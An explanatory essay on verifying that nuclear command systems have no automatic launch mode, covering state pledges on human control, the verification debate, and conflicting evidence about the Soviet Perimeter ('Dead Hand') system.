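# Verifying that nuclear command systems have no automatic launch mode

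## Automatic launch modes and the pledges against them

A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state decides on, orders and carries out the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and seven of them have stated or endorsed the principle that humans must control the decision to use them. These states have no agreed procedure for checking that another's command software lacks a mode that could order a launch without a human act. Some specialists think no such procedure could work. Foreign inspectors would have to read some of the most secret code a state owns, and even that might not prove that the mode is absent.

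Whether these specialists are right depends partly on what exactly the inspectors would be looking for.

### From warning to launch

States organise their nuclear command systems differently and keep most of the details secret. They also use the term NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that it refers mainly to software and applications in China, but to a whole infrastructure in the United States. Still, any such system has to take the same four steps.

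A nuclear launch has four steps: warning, decision, transmission and execution. First, satellites, radars and intelligence staff gather signs of an attack, and computers combine them into a picture for the leadership. The national leader or leaders then decide whether to order the use of nuclear weapons. If they do, the order goes to the forces with codes that prove it genuine. The crews of missiles, submarines and aircraft check the order and carry it out.

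American doctrine divides the work slightly differently. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction, along with continuous planning and force management. The actual systems are much less neatly organized than this list. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

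Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that a leader's launch order always passes down a human chain of command. In no state whose arrangements are known can the leader launch nuclear weapons just by pressing a button. The chain must deliver properly authorised orders to the launchers and prevent any launch without proper authorisation.

### What counts as an automatic mode

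An automatic mode is a setting that, once someone has switched it on, lets the system issue a valid launch order based on sensor and communication inputs, with no further human act. An order is valid if the people or machines that receive it would accept it as genuine, so the system must be able to use the necessary codes. The mode automates the decision to launch but not necessarily the execution. A computer could send an order with the right codes to a human crew trained to obey it, and the crew might have no way of telling that no leader had sent it.

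A system is in an automatic launch mode, rather than a similar mode, if data arriving after the last human act required for a launch order determine whether the order goes out.

Automated warning does not meet the test. A computer may combine radar and satellite data and report an attack, sometimes wrongly. In 1979 a training tape loaded into an operational American command computer set off a false alarm, and in 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system falsely reported an incoming American missile attack. In both cases people still had to decide how to respond. Automated transmission does not meet the test either, since a network that encrypts, routes and repeats an order by itself only transmits a decision a person has already made.

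Under pre-delegation, leaders authorize lower-ranking people in advance to order a launch, for instance if an attack destroys the capital. This may be dangerous, but a person still decides at the time. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode, so that the missiles aren't destroyed on the ground. Shanahan notes that this can compress the process into minutes. That time pressure is one reason a state might want an automatic mode, but if a leader orders the launch within those minutes, it is not automatic.

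Much of the debate uses different terms, taken from the control of conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) uses the US Defense Department's definition, under which a human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine, which otherwise goes ahead. In a fully automated system, the human is out of the loop. An automatic launch mode with a countdown and a cancel button would leave the leader on the loop, but it would still be automatic because the order goes out if everyone who could cancel it is asleep, cut off or dead.

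A harder case is an officer who approves whatever the screen recommends. Lin describes a similar command chain, with no humans in it from the satellites up to a high-confidence recommendation, which the national leader then accepts or rejects. The leader is technically in the loop but knows only what the machine supplies, and people tend to defer to computers, which psychologists call automation bias. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, raise the same doubt about armed robots, asking whether an operator really "selects" a target when only one is offered and saying "Go" is enough. They would require a commander to have enough information to judge the attack without relying on the machine's assessment.

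By the test above, an officer who approves everything is not part of an automatic mode, because no order goes out until the officer acts. This result is uncomfortable, because an officer who looks only at the screen adds no safeguard. The 1979 tape fed in the data that a real attack would have produced, and only someone who looked beyond the sensors could have known it was false. There is still a good reason to draw the line here. The officer's passivity comes from training, habit and time pressure, which are not in the software. Inspectors who read every line of code would find a step that waits for approval, but they could not tell from the code whether the officer would exercise any judgment before giving it.

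Suppose a leader who fears an attack switches the mode on, and the system launches three days later. This is a clear example of an automatic mode. The government could say that a human made the decision, because a human act started the process. But the leader chose only a rule. The sensors later determined whether its conditions were met, and a faulty sensor could have wrongly indicated that they were.

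A leader who orders a launch for six o'clock the next morning is in a different position, because that leader has already decided to launch. The same is true of the president in a case that Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, raised in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The president approves a whole attack plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval for each strike. Later data may determine how those strikes go, but a person has already decided to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi was speculating about the distant future; no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy now.

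### A few lines of ordinary logic

Most public discussion treats automatic launch as a problem of artificial intelligence. The mode itself needs none. In outline it could be as short as this:

```
if mode_on and attack_detected and leaders_silent_for > limit:
    issue_launch_order()
```

Nearly all the difficulty is in "attack_detected", which may stand for a worldwide network of sensors and perhaps some machine learning. States build that part anyway, for warning. A ban would forbid the connection between the warning and the launch order, which a programmer could have written decades ago. The most commonly cited precedent, the Soviet system called Perimeter or Dead Hand, dates from the Cold War.

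Lin similarly calls machine learning just another way of programming a computer, and notes that most computers in the nuclear enterprise run conventionally written programs. Gubrud and Altmann thought that making some armed drones fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Their proposed treaty might have exempted very simple devices, such as mines and proximity fuses, as merely "automatic", and banned only more complex "autonomous" ones. A similar exemption for nuclear command would defeat the purpose, because a simple rule would launch the missiles as surely as a sophisticated one. More sophisticated software might not prevent mistakes, either. Lin thinks an AI interpreting the sensor data in 1979 would almost certainly have taken the training tape for a real attack.

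Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. But the idea has a strategic logic, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines the possibility that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions therefore does not necessarily rule out an automatic mode, but a promise to keep humans in those decisions can, even if it does not mention AI. Existing pledges differ in which of these promises they make.

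### What the states have promised

The pledges are recent. In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea weird when he suggested such a statement in mid-2021.

The most broadly worded pledge came a year later, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three states promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Informing" covers warning, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. Shanahan points out that the paper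 does not mention AI, so the promise also covers an automatic mode built from ordinary logic. But each government can judge for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" is weaker than a rule that nothing happens until a human acts.

The United States used almost the same formula in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but with a human "in the loop". So did the states that endorsed the Blueprint for Action at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, including the same three governments and Pakistan. Shanahan found the formula in the first version of an American political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Britain separately promised, in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI.

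China joined the United States in a narrower statement. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader who had switched on an automatic mode days earlier could claim to have kept control of that decision. The Chinese account of the meeting, which Lin quotes, uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI". Read strictly, that wording does not cover an automatic system that follows a simple rule without AI. Vaddi, who worked on the issue in government, would not call the statement an agreement.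 He considered it a win to get the same sentence into both countries' accounts of the meeting, and thought it showed that they shared an intention.

The United States Congress addressed the other end of the process, transmission and execution, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. It declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the functioning of weapons, through the validation of messages from command authorities, or by weakening the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress also saw opportunities for AI to make early warning networks more secure. The policy covers only AI, so it does not apply to the few lines of logic above. It also assumes a presidential decision to execute, which an automatic mode would replace.

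In a November 2025 white paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, China called it essential that people bear the final responsibility and control "all relevant weapons systems", so that nobody can take "unauthorized actions". This stated purpose is narrower than the call for human control, because a launch by an automatic mode that the leadership had approved and switched on would hardly count as unauthorised.

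In its report to the NPT review conference of spring 2026, Russia gave an assurance of "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the highest military and political leadership. It also recalled that under its doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on the report, treats this as the first Russian statement of its kind. The assurance is not limited to AI, though "decisive" is open to the same reading as the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has been wary of more exact language. In December 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

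In its May 2026 report, the United States promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. It dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", which was in the 2022 version. The Arms Control Association reads the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and it may be only that, but read literally, one human anywhere in the process of informing the president would now satisfy part of it. France referred to its 2022 promise. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan, in a submission to the United Nations on military AI, supported the principle of meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

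| Statement | Steps it covers | Limited to AI by its wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | None by name; "political control" of the weapons | No |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | All four, where an action is "critical" | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Decision | Not in the American text; the Chinese text contrasts humans with AI |
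| United States Congress, section 1638, act for 2025 | Transmission and execution | Yes |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | None by name; "relevant weapons systems" | No |
| India, February 2026 | Decision | No |
| Russia, NPT report, 2026 | Decision; the others in general terms | No |
| United States, NPT report, May 2026 | All four | No |
| France, NPT report, 2026 | As in July 2022 | No |
| Pakistan, submission to the United Nations | Decision | No |

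None of these statements provides for verification. In the 2022 working paper, the three Western governments say they seek "reciprocal and verifiable" arms control treaties, but a page later they promise human control without any means of verifying it. In 2026 the United States told the review conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss its national report, but this did not oblige any government to disclose anything.

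Nothing firmer has followed. The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended without consensus on a final document (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The previous autumn, the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on human control, sponsored by Mexico, despite opposition from the nuclear-weapon states. In September, Daryl Kimball found in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there were still no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and that the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. He called for a formal commitment, ideally a binding one. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still described the move from a broad principle to operational safeguards as work to be done.

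### Verification, and the argument that it cannot work

Verification is the gathering and judging of information to decide whether a party is keeping an agreement. An agreement's verification protocol sets out what each side must declare, whom it must admit and what the visitors may see. Gubrud and Altmann describe how widely practice varies. Under some agreements each state watches the others as best it can, while under others an international organisation sends inspectors with technical equipment. A few bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them.

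No protocol catches every violation, so arms control uses a standard called effective verification. Under this standard, the parties must be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Gubrud and Altmann apply a similar idea to armed robots in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* They want monitoring to reveal any activities large enough to pose a significant strategic threat, and they want to ensure that no state would consider the uncertain military gain from cheating worth the risks.

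The standard suits weapons that states can count. A few missiles above a limit change little, and building enough of them to matter takes time, during which satellites may detect the work. Counting doesn't help with an automatic mode, because a single copy is a full violation. The mode can lie unused for years, and the time between switching it on and a launch might be too short for any response, so a check that met the standard would have to find it while it was still switched off. It is less clear how much benefit there would be to deny, since a hidden mode may give its owner little that a human chain of command does not.

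Lin concludes that this kind of verification is not achievable, though he is writing about whether rivals could agree to limit AI in nuclear matters generally, and above all AI that would help one side destroy the other's weapons first. In the past, he writes, a state's rivals could use satellites to watch it build submarines and silos and test its missiles, but AI work happens out of sight. On-site inspections would add little, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and a determined adversary could disguise the code's purpose. Gubrud and Altmann, writing about autonomous weapons, consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they add that states would deem the attempt "far too intrusive".

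Applied to automatic launch modes, the argument has five premises. The fourth is Gubrud and Altmann's and the rest are Lin's.

1. Nobody can see an automatic mode from outside the country that has it.
2. Inspectors would therefore have to read the code running on the command system's computers.
3. The host can disguise that code, or replace it after the inspectors have left.
4. States will not let foreigners read it.

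So nobody can verify a ban on automatic modes. The last premise turns this into advice:

5. States should not rely on a ban that nobody can verify.

Lin writes only about disguise. Replacement is a natural extension, and Gubrud and Altmann come close to it when they suggest that installing new software might be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous. Disguise and refusal are separate obstacles, and either alone would make an inspection fail. Lin expects the difficulties to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, so his conclusion would hold even if every state admitted inspectors. If disguise is harder than he supposes, states' willingness to admit inspectors would matter a great deal.

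He also advises against reliance because states that agreed to give up AI in their nuclear forces would lose civilian and military capabilities that might be quite useful. This is a serious objection to the broad limits he discusses, but a much weaker one to a ban on automatic modes, which by his own account nobody seriously proposes to build.

Other writers on verification are more hopeful. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that enough preparation would make the problems of verifying an AI treaty no harder than those nuclear arms control has already handled. But he is discussing AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, while a launch mode needs only a few lines of text on an existing computer. Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can check the software but still want their treaty, with tamper-proof records to show after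 an attack whether a human had ordered it.

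## What can be seen from outside: the case of Perimeter

Lin's first premise is that nobody can see an automatic mode from outside the country that has it. Arms control has long depended on observation from outside, which worked partly because negotiators chose to limit things their instruments could detect.

### What satellites could count

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors for monitoring another state from outside its territory. The first agreement to limit strategic missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, provided for no inspectors and relied on these means alone. Satellites of that period could show silos, which take months to dig, and submarines under construction, but not what was inside a silo or how many warheads a missile carried. So the negotiators limited silos, submarines and launch tubes rather than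 warheads. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

Verification was harder where a weapon limited by treaty looked like one that was not. A missile with one warhead can sit in the same kind of silo as a missile with several. The follow-up treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, solved this with a counting rule. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. For aircraft, the treaty used "functionally related observable differences". To be left out of the count, a plane had to look different from a bomber in a way that affected what it could do. A fuselage without a bomb bay might have met this requirement.

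The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical from the outside, so inspectors could not distinguish them in photographs. The SS-25 travelled in a closed canister, and the Americans worried that a canister might hold an SS-20 instead. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors had to be on Soviet soil, but they could tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector, without opening the canister or seeing a warhead.

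In each of these cases, the banned or limited weapon had a physical feature that its owner could not easily remove while keeping the weapon useful. Fujimoto and Benz point out that such checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI systems have nothing comparable. They mean neural networks, whose behaviour even their makers cannot fully predict. An automatic launch mode may be a few lines of predictable code, but it too need not have any physical feature of its own to measure.

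Suppose a state builds two reserve command posts from the same drawings. In one, when detectors report nuclear explosions and the lines to the capital fail, a lamp comes on and an officer turns a key to start the transmitter. In the other, the signal that lights the lamp also starts the transmitter. Both posts have the same antennas, cables, guards and power supply, and both need the same detectors, because the officer also has to know about the explosions. The automatic post may even have an officer in it to look after the equipment. Neither a satellite nor a neutron detector could tell the two posts apart.

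A treaty could instead ban some of the visible equipment, such as rockets that broadcast launch orders. But that would also ban some systems under human control, and a state could still run an automatic mode over ordinary radio.

States do try to infer from a rival's hardware how the rival means to use it, with discouraging results. Soviet analysts saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos had relatively weak covers and stood close together. The missiles looked unlikely to survive an attack, so the Soviet high command concluded that they were meant for a first strike, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). The United States did keep a pre-emptive option in its war plans, but it also planned to retaliate, and analysts could not tell from the silos which plan a president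 would choose.

### How Perimeter passes on an order

The Soviet Perimeter system, which Russia inherited, is the best test of the premise, because outside observers have argued for more than thirty years about whether it has an automatic mode. Its nickname, Dead Hand, properly refers only to that disputed mode. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Perimeter itself as one of several channels for delivering a launch order when an attack has damaged the normal chain of command.

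In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a *preliminary command*, which opened the channels that a launch order would use. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central command, would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". They could send it on fairly weak evidence because it did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after that, Podvig notes, the leaders could choose not to respond.

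But the leaders might die while they waited, so the preliminary command also authorised at least one *reserve command post* to issue a launch order itself. The post could do this only if there had been nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes equipment that checks whether communications with the supreme commander have failed, and detectors that apparently record seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions.

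If the reserve post issues the launch order, *command missiles* carry it. These rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order and the authorisation codes by radio for 20 to 50 minutes. The signal reaches the silos without passing through any intermediate headquarters, and the missiles there can launch without any action by their crews.

Execution can be automatic once the command missiles take off. The dispute is about what happens just before that, at the reserve post. If somebody there has to act after the conditions are met, Perimeter is a very robust radio combined with pre-delegation. If the post sends the order by itself, Perimeter has an automatic mode, because the preliminary command is the last human act and everything after it depends on the detectors.

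Early designs of Perimeter included an automatic launch mode. Under the original plan described in the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would then launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. This would have let the leaders cancel a launch after a false alarm while guaranteeing retaliation if they died. The Soviet Union later rejected the plan, partly because of the danger that nobody could stop the process once it had started.

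Thompson (2009), writing in *Wired*, drew on long conversations with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Yarynich thought Perimeter existed "to avoid a tragic mistake", because it relieved leaders of the pressure to launch before they were sure they were under attack. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could turn the system on and wait, then turn it off if the alarm was false, for example because the radar had picked up geese. This benefit does not depend on automation, since an officer in a bunker could relieve that pressure as well as a computer could.

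### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, launched 40 minutes apart in what seemed an unremarkable test. Nine years later, Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former American missile launch officer, explained the test's purpose in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). He drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and on American officials who confirmed key details.

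By his account, the General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending what he calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and enabled the station to act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to an SS-20 carrying a radio transmitter at the Kapustin Yar test site. The SS-20 flew to within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. An SS-18 in Kazakhstan left its silo and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

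American sensors could record when and where the two missiles took off and where they went. A very good analyst might have guessed that the first had launched the second over an impressive radio link. But the recordings would not have shown whether someone at the station near Moscow had pressed a button after the detectors reported an attack or the equipment had completed the order alone. The SS-20 would have received the same signal and flown the same path in either case.

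Even a perfect recording of the exercise might not have shown whether the system had an automatic launch mode, because operators could have run the test by hand and left an automatic setting unused.

When Blair's article appeared, some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support it, according to a New York Times report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993). Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military who had advised the CIA, found it "quite credible". He said many of the pieces had been known for some time, but not the link between them. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said his instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that", but he advised caution about ruling it out because they had done other things people thought they wouldn't. Cornwell (1993), in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave*, wrote that specialists considered Blair's account unlikely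 but by no means impossible.

James Woolsey was running the CIA at the time. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told him about the device sixteen years later, he answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." If he was sincere, then a CIA director did not know for certain how the system worked, even though the United States had tracked the system's missiles in flight.

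The Soviet side had similar trouble with American systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews about the Cold War that John Hines, who worked for the Pentagon contractor BDM, conducted with former Soviet officers and weapons designers in the early 1990s. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, had spent 26 years on the General Staff and directed the writing of its secret manual of strategy. He told Hines that the United States had built an automatic system of this kind before the Soviet Union did. Hines replied that the American command rockets required someone to push a button, and Danilevich agreed. He knew of the rockets and even remembered their name, but he had first described them as part of an automatic system.

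### What the insiders said

Hines asked several people about the Dead Hand. Their answers conflict.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, had been responsible for the service's control systems. In December 1992 he told Hines that the Soviet Union had a system "which would automatically launch all missiles remaining in our arsenal", even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. A combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that "the system is not on" and was to be activated only in a crisis. The system he described, as Hines and colleagues recorded it, has almost exactly an automatic launch mode.

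Four days later, Danilevich gave a less consistent account. He first described a missile that would launch after a massive strike and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". Later in the same conversation he called automation a dangerous business that could cause an accidental nuclear war. He said there had been such an idea, but "this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice". The two statements may be compatible, since the first could refer to automatic execution after a human order. Hines and colleagues had this interview on tape, but the transcriber could not make out the words at one of the most important points, where Danilevich says what became of the idea, and had to guess.

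Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the head of the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, gave the fullest description of the trigger in June 1993. He said the central control system could launch the command missiles directly, or the decision-maker at the centre could release a block, handing control to automatic triggers associated with each missile. Light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in air density would then set them off. Blair instead described a single radio station that gathers the signals and composes the order, so the two also disagree about the basic layout of the machinery.

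When Kataev said something was definitely operational by the early 1980s, he was answering a question from Hines about "the missiles". Everyone agrees that the command missiles existed. Kataev may have meant the trigger too, but Hines did not ask about it separately. People have still read Kataev as a witness that the automatic mode was in service. Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the Soviet Union had deployed the trigger, and they list Kataev among their sources.

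In September 1993, Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the system, including its seismic, light and radiation sensors. The institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then turned it down, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines nine months before this interview that the system was in place. Hines and colleagues remarked on the coincidence in brackets, but the published record contains no second interview in which Korobushin explains it.

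Several explanations are possible. Korobushin may have exaggerated to impress an American, whose country he had long feared would strike first. He may have helped stop Surikov's design and known of another that went ahead. Or he may have described the command missiles and a design for the trigger as if they were one finished system. Surikov knew his own project best but may not have known about others. He gains little from his account, which counts in its favor, because a designer has more reason to boast that the state built his invention than to admit that a marshal rejected it.

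The interviews also differ in quality. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately so that they would not influence one another, but they admit that this was not always possible. Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office and Kataev took part, so he had heard Korobushin's version six months before he gave his own. The summaries of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews come from notes, not tapes, so the English wording is not exactly theirs, and a disputed verb may be the note-taker's choice.

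Blair's article appeared less than a month after the Surikov interview. He wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". He didn't say whether the order could go out only after the team had performed those procedures. If so, the system had no automatic mode, although the team might have performed them without thinking. If the team merely kept the generators running, the system did have an automatic mode. Blair also described American arrangements under which commanders could order retaliation after losing contact with the national authorities and seeing signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are much the same as Perimeter's, but people make the decision.

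Yarynich's account puts a person at the same point in the Soviet system. In Thompson's article, he says that the Soviet Union rejected the fully automatic designs. When the conditions are met, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also noted this feature. Yarynich and Blair may therefore have been describing the same few people in the same bunker, and disagreeing about whether what those people did counted as a decision. Burr and Savranskaya cite a 2003 newspaper article in which Blair still held that the automatic trigger had become operational, along with a 2002 book by the military historian Steven Zaloga.

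The best evidence against an automatic mode comes from documents. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's department for military industry, complained in an internal paper that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. The leadership would activate the system in a crisis, and Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when that happened. He had little reason to write this if the system was already in service, and he was not writing for foreigners. The paper also fits Surikov's account. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. If he rejected the design in that post, as Hines inferred, he did so at about the time of the missile test or later.

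Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that automatic launch lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this mode. Even if contact with the leaders had been lost, someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation. This is probably correct for the 1980s. But Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post would have had. Belyakov's paper is much stronger evidence against a finished system than against a prototype or a later system.

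### How much a witness is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way of working out how far each piece of evidence should change an outsider's mind. It uses odds instead of percentages:

```
odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the mode exists)
                         ÷ (chance of this evidence if it does not)
```

Suppose an analyst in 1984 thinks there is a 20% chance that Perimeter has an automatic mode, and then observes a test in which two missiles are launched 40 minutes apart. Such a test is equally likely whether a person or a computer gives the order, so the probability is still 20%. More sensors and sharper photographs would not change this, because they would only give more detail about launches that both hypotheses predict.

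Testing command missiles is only weak evidence that a state wants an automatic mode. The missiles may be more useful to such a state, but any state that fears losing its normal communications has a reason to build them. The American command rockets, for example, needed someone to push a button.

Suppose a witness then reports that the automatic mode exists. Witnesses make mistakes, boast and misunderstand questions, so assume the report is only twice as likely if the mode exists as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%, a larger change than the missile test produced.

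The table continues the example with evidence like that from the 1990s. The ratios are invented, and each row starts from the result of the row above.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the mode exists, compared with if it does not | Probability of an automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 20% |
| Missile test | Equal | 20% |
| A witness reports the mode | Twice | 33% |
| An independent witness also reports it | Twice | 50% |
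| A third witness denies it | Half | 33% |
| A fourth witness denies it | Half | 20% |
| An internal paper complains that the system has not received enough attention | One tenth | 2% |

After four witnesses, the analyst is back where they started. The BDM interviews leave a reader in roughly the same position if they are all given equal weight, which they do not deserve. The rows for the witnesses also assume that each one speaks independently. If Kataev would have repeated Korobushin's story whether or not it was true, his report adds no evidence and should not be counted separately.

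The same problem affects the published literature. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that almost no information is available about the Russian command system, and its description relies on a 1995 book by Blair and on work by Yarynich and Zaloga. Podvig's 2025 paper relies partly on a later book by Yarynich for the conditions for a launch from the reserve post. The same account in four publications may therefore come from only two people.

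The starting estimate matters too. After the first witness, an analyst who shared Gates's first instinct and began at 5% would be at just under 10%, while one who began at 50% would be at 67%. After hearing the same testimony, they could still reasonably disagree about whether to trust a Soviet pledge.

Verification has to reassure, which is harder than raising suspicion. To lower the probability that the mode exists from 20% to 1%, an analyst would need evidence about 25 times as likely if the mode is absent as if it is present. A serving officer's denial is far weaker evidence than that, because an officer whose government had promised not to have such a mode would deny it in either case. Reports that the mode exists can also be unreliable, because a government may want its enemies to believe in an automatic response. Belyakov's paper is valuable because he wrote it for colleagues and had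 no reason to mislead a foreign reader. Inspectors cannot get such evidence by asking for it, because anyone writing for them might have a reason to mislead them.

### What people can add

Lin's premise holds for satellites, radars and other instruments, but not for every way of learning about a system from outside. Everything outsiders know about Perimeter's decision logic came from people who worked on it or from papers they left behind. Insiders can describe decision rules that instruments cannot detect, much as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme described its laboratories. They can also tell an inspector where to look. Before Blair's interviews, an American inspector would have had little reason to ask about one particular radio station in the Moscow military district.

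The possibility of a leak may also discourage a government from cheating. A system like Perimeter needs missile designers, sensor specialists, test crews and duty officers, any of whom might talk. This deterrent is weaker for the automatic mode itself, because only the few people who connected the detectors to the command missiles would need to know about it. Hundreds of others could build and test those parts believing that an officer would always give the order.

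The testimony about Perimeter also came much too late to count as effective verification. Hines heard about the Dead Hand in December 1992, eight years after the test and a year after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and the public could not read his interviews until 2009. Arms control cannot count on the collapse of one of the parties to produce such testimony. The men who spoke to Hines had retired or lost their institutions, and some of his earlier interviewees had been too nervous to let him use a tape recorder.

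Even an honest witness can describe only the system he knew. Surikov could say what Akhromeev had decided about one design in the 1980s. If a later chief of staff had reversed that decision, a programmer could have added the connection without Surikov hearing of it. In 2009, Podvig called Perimeter "just another cog in the machine", while Thompson reported that it was still armed. Podvig now thinks the basic Soviet procedures probably survive in Russia, though some details may have changed.

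## What a code inspection would have to show

To check a command system still in service without waiting for insiders to talk, inspectors would have to examine its computers. Lin doubts this would help, since a determined host could disguise the code. He cites *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as reaching a similar conclusion, but that article is more optimistic than he suggests and lists intrusive inspection among the possible ways to check limits on military software.

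### Why tests are not enough

Inspectors might prefer to test the system instead of reading its code. They could connect a command computer to simulated sensors that report an attack and see whether the computer issues a launch order while nobody touches the controls.

Suppose the computer has only 40 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a particular radar reports missiles or a particular telephone line is dead. Each input doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take about 35 years.

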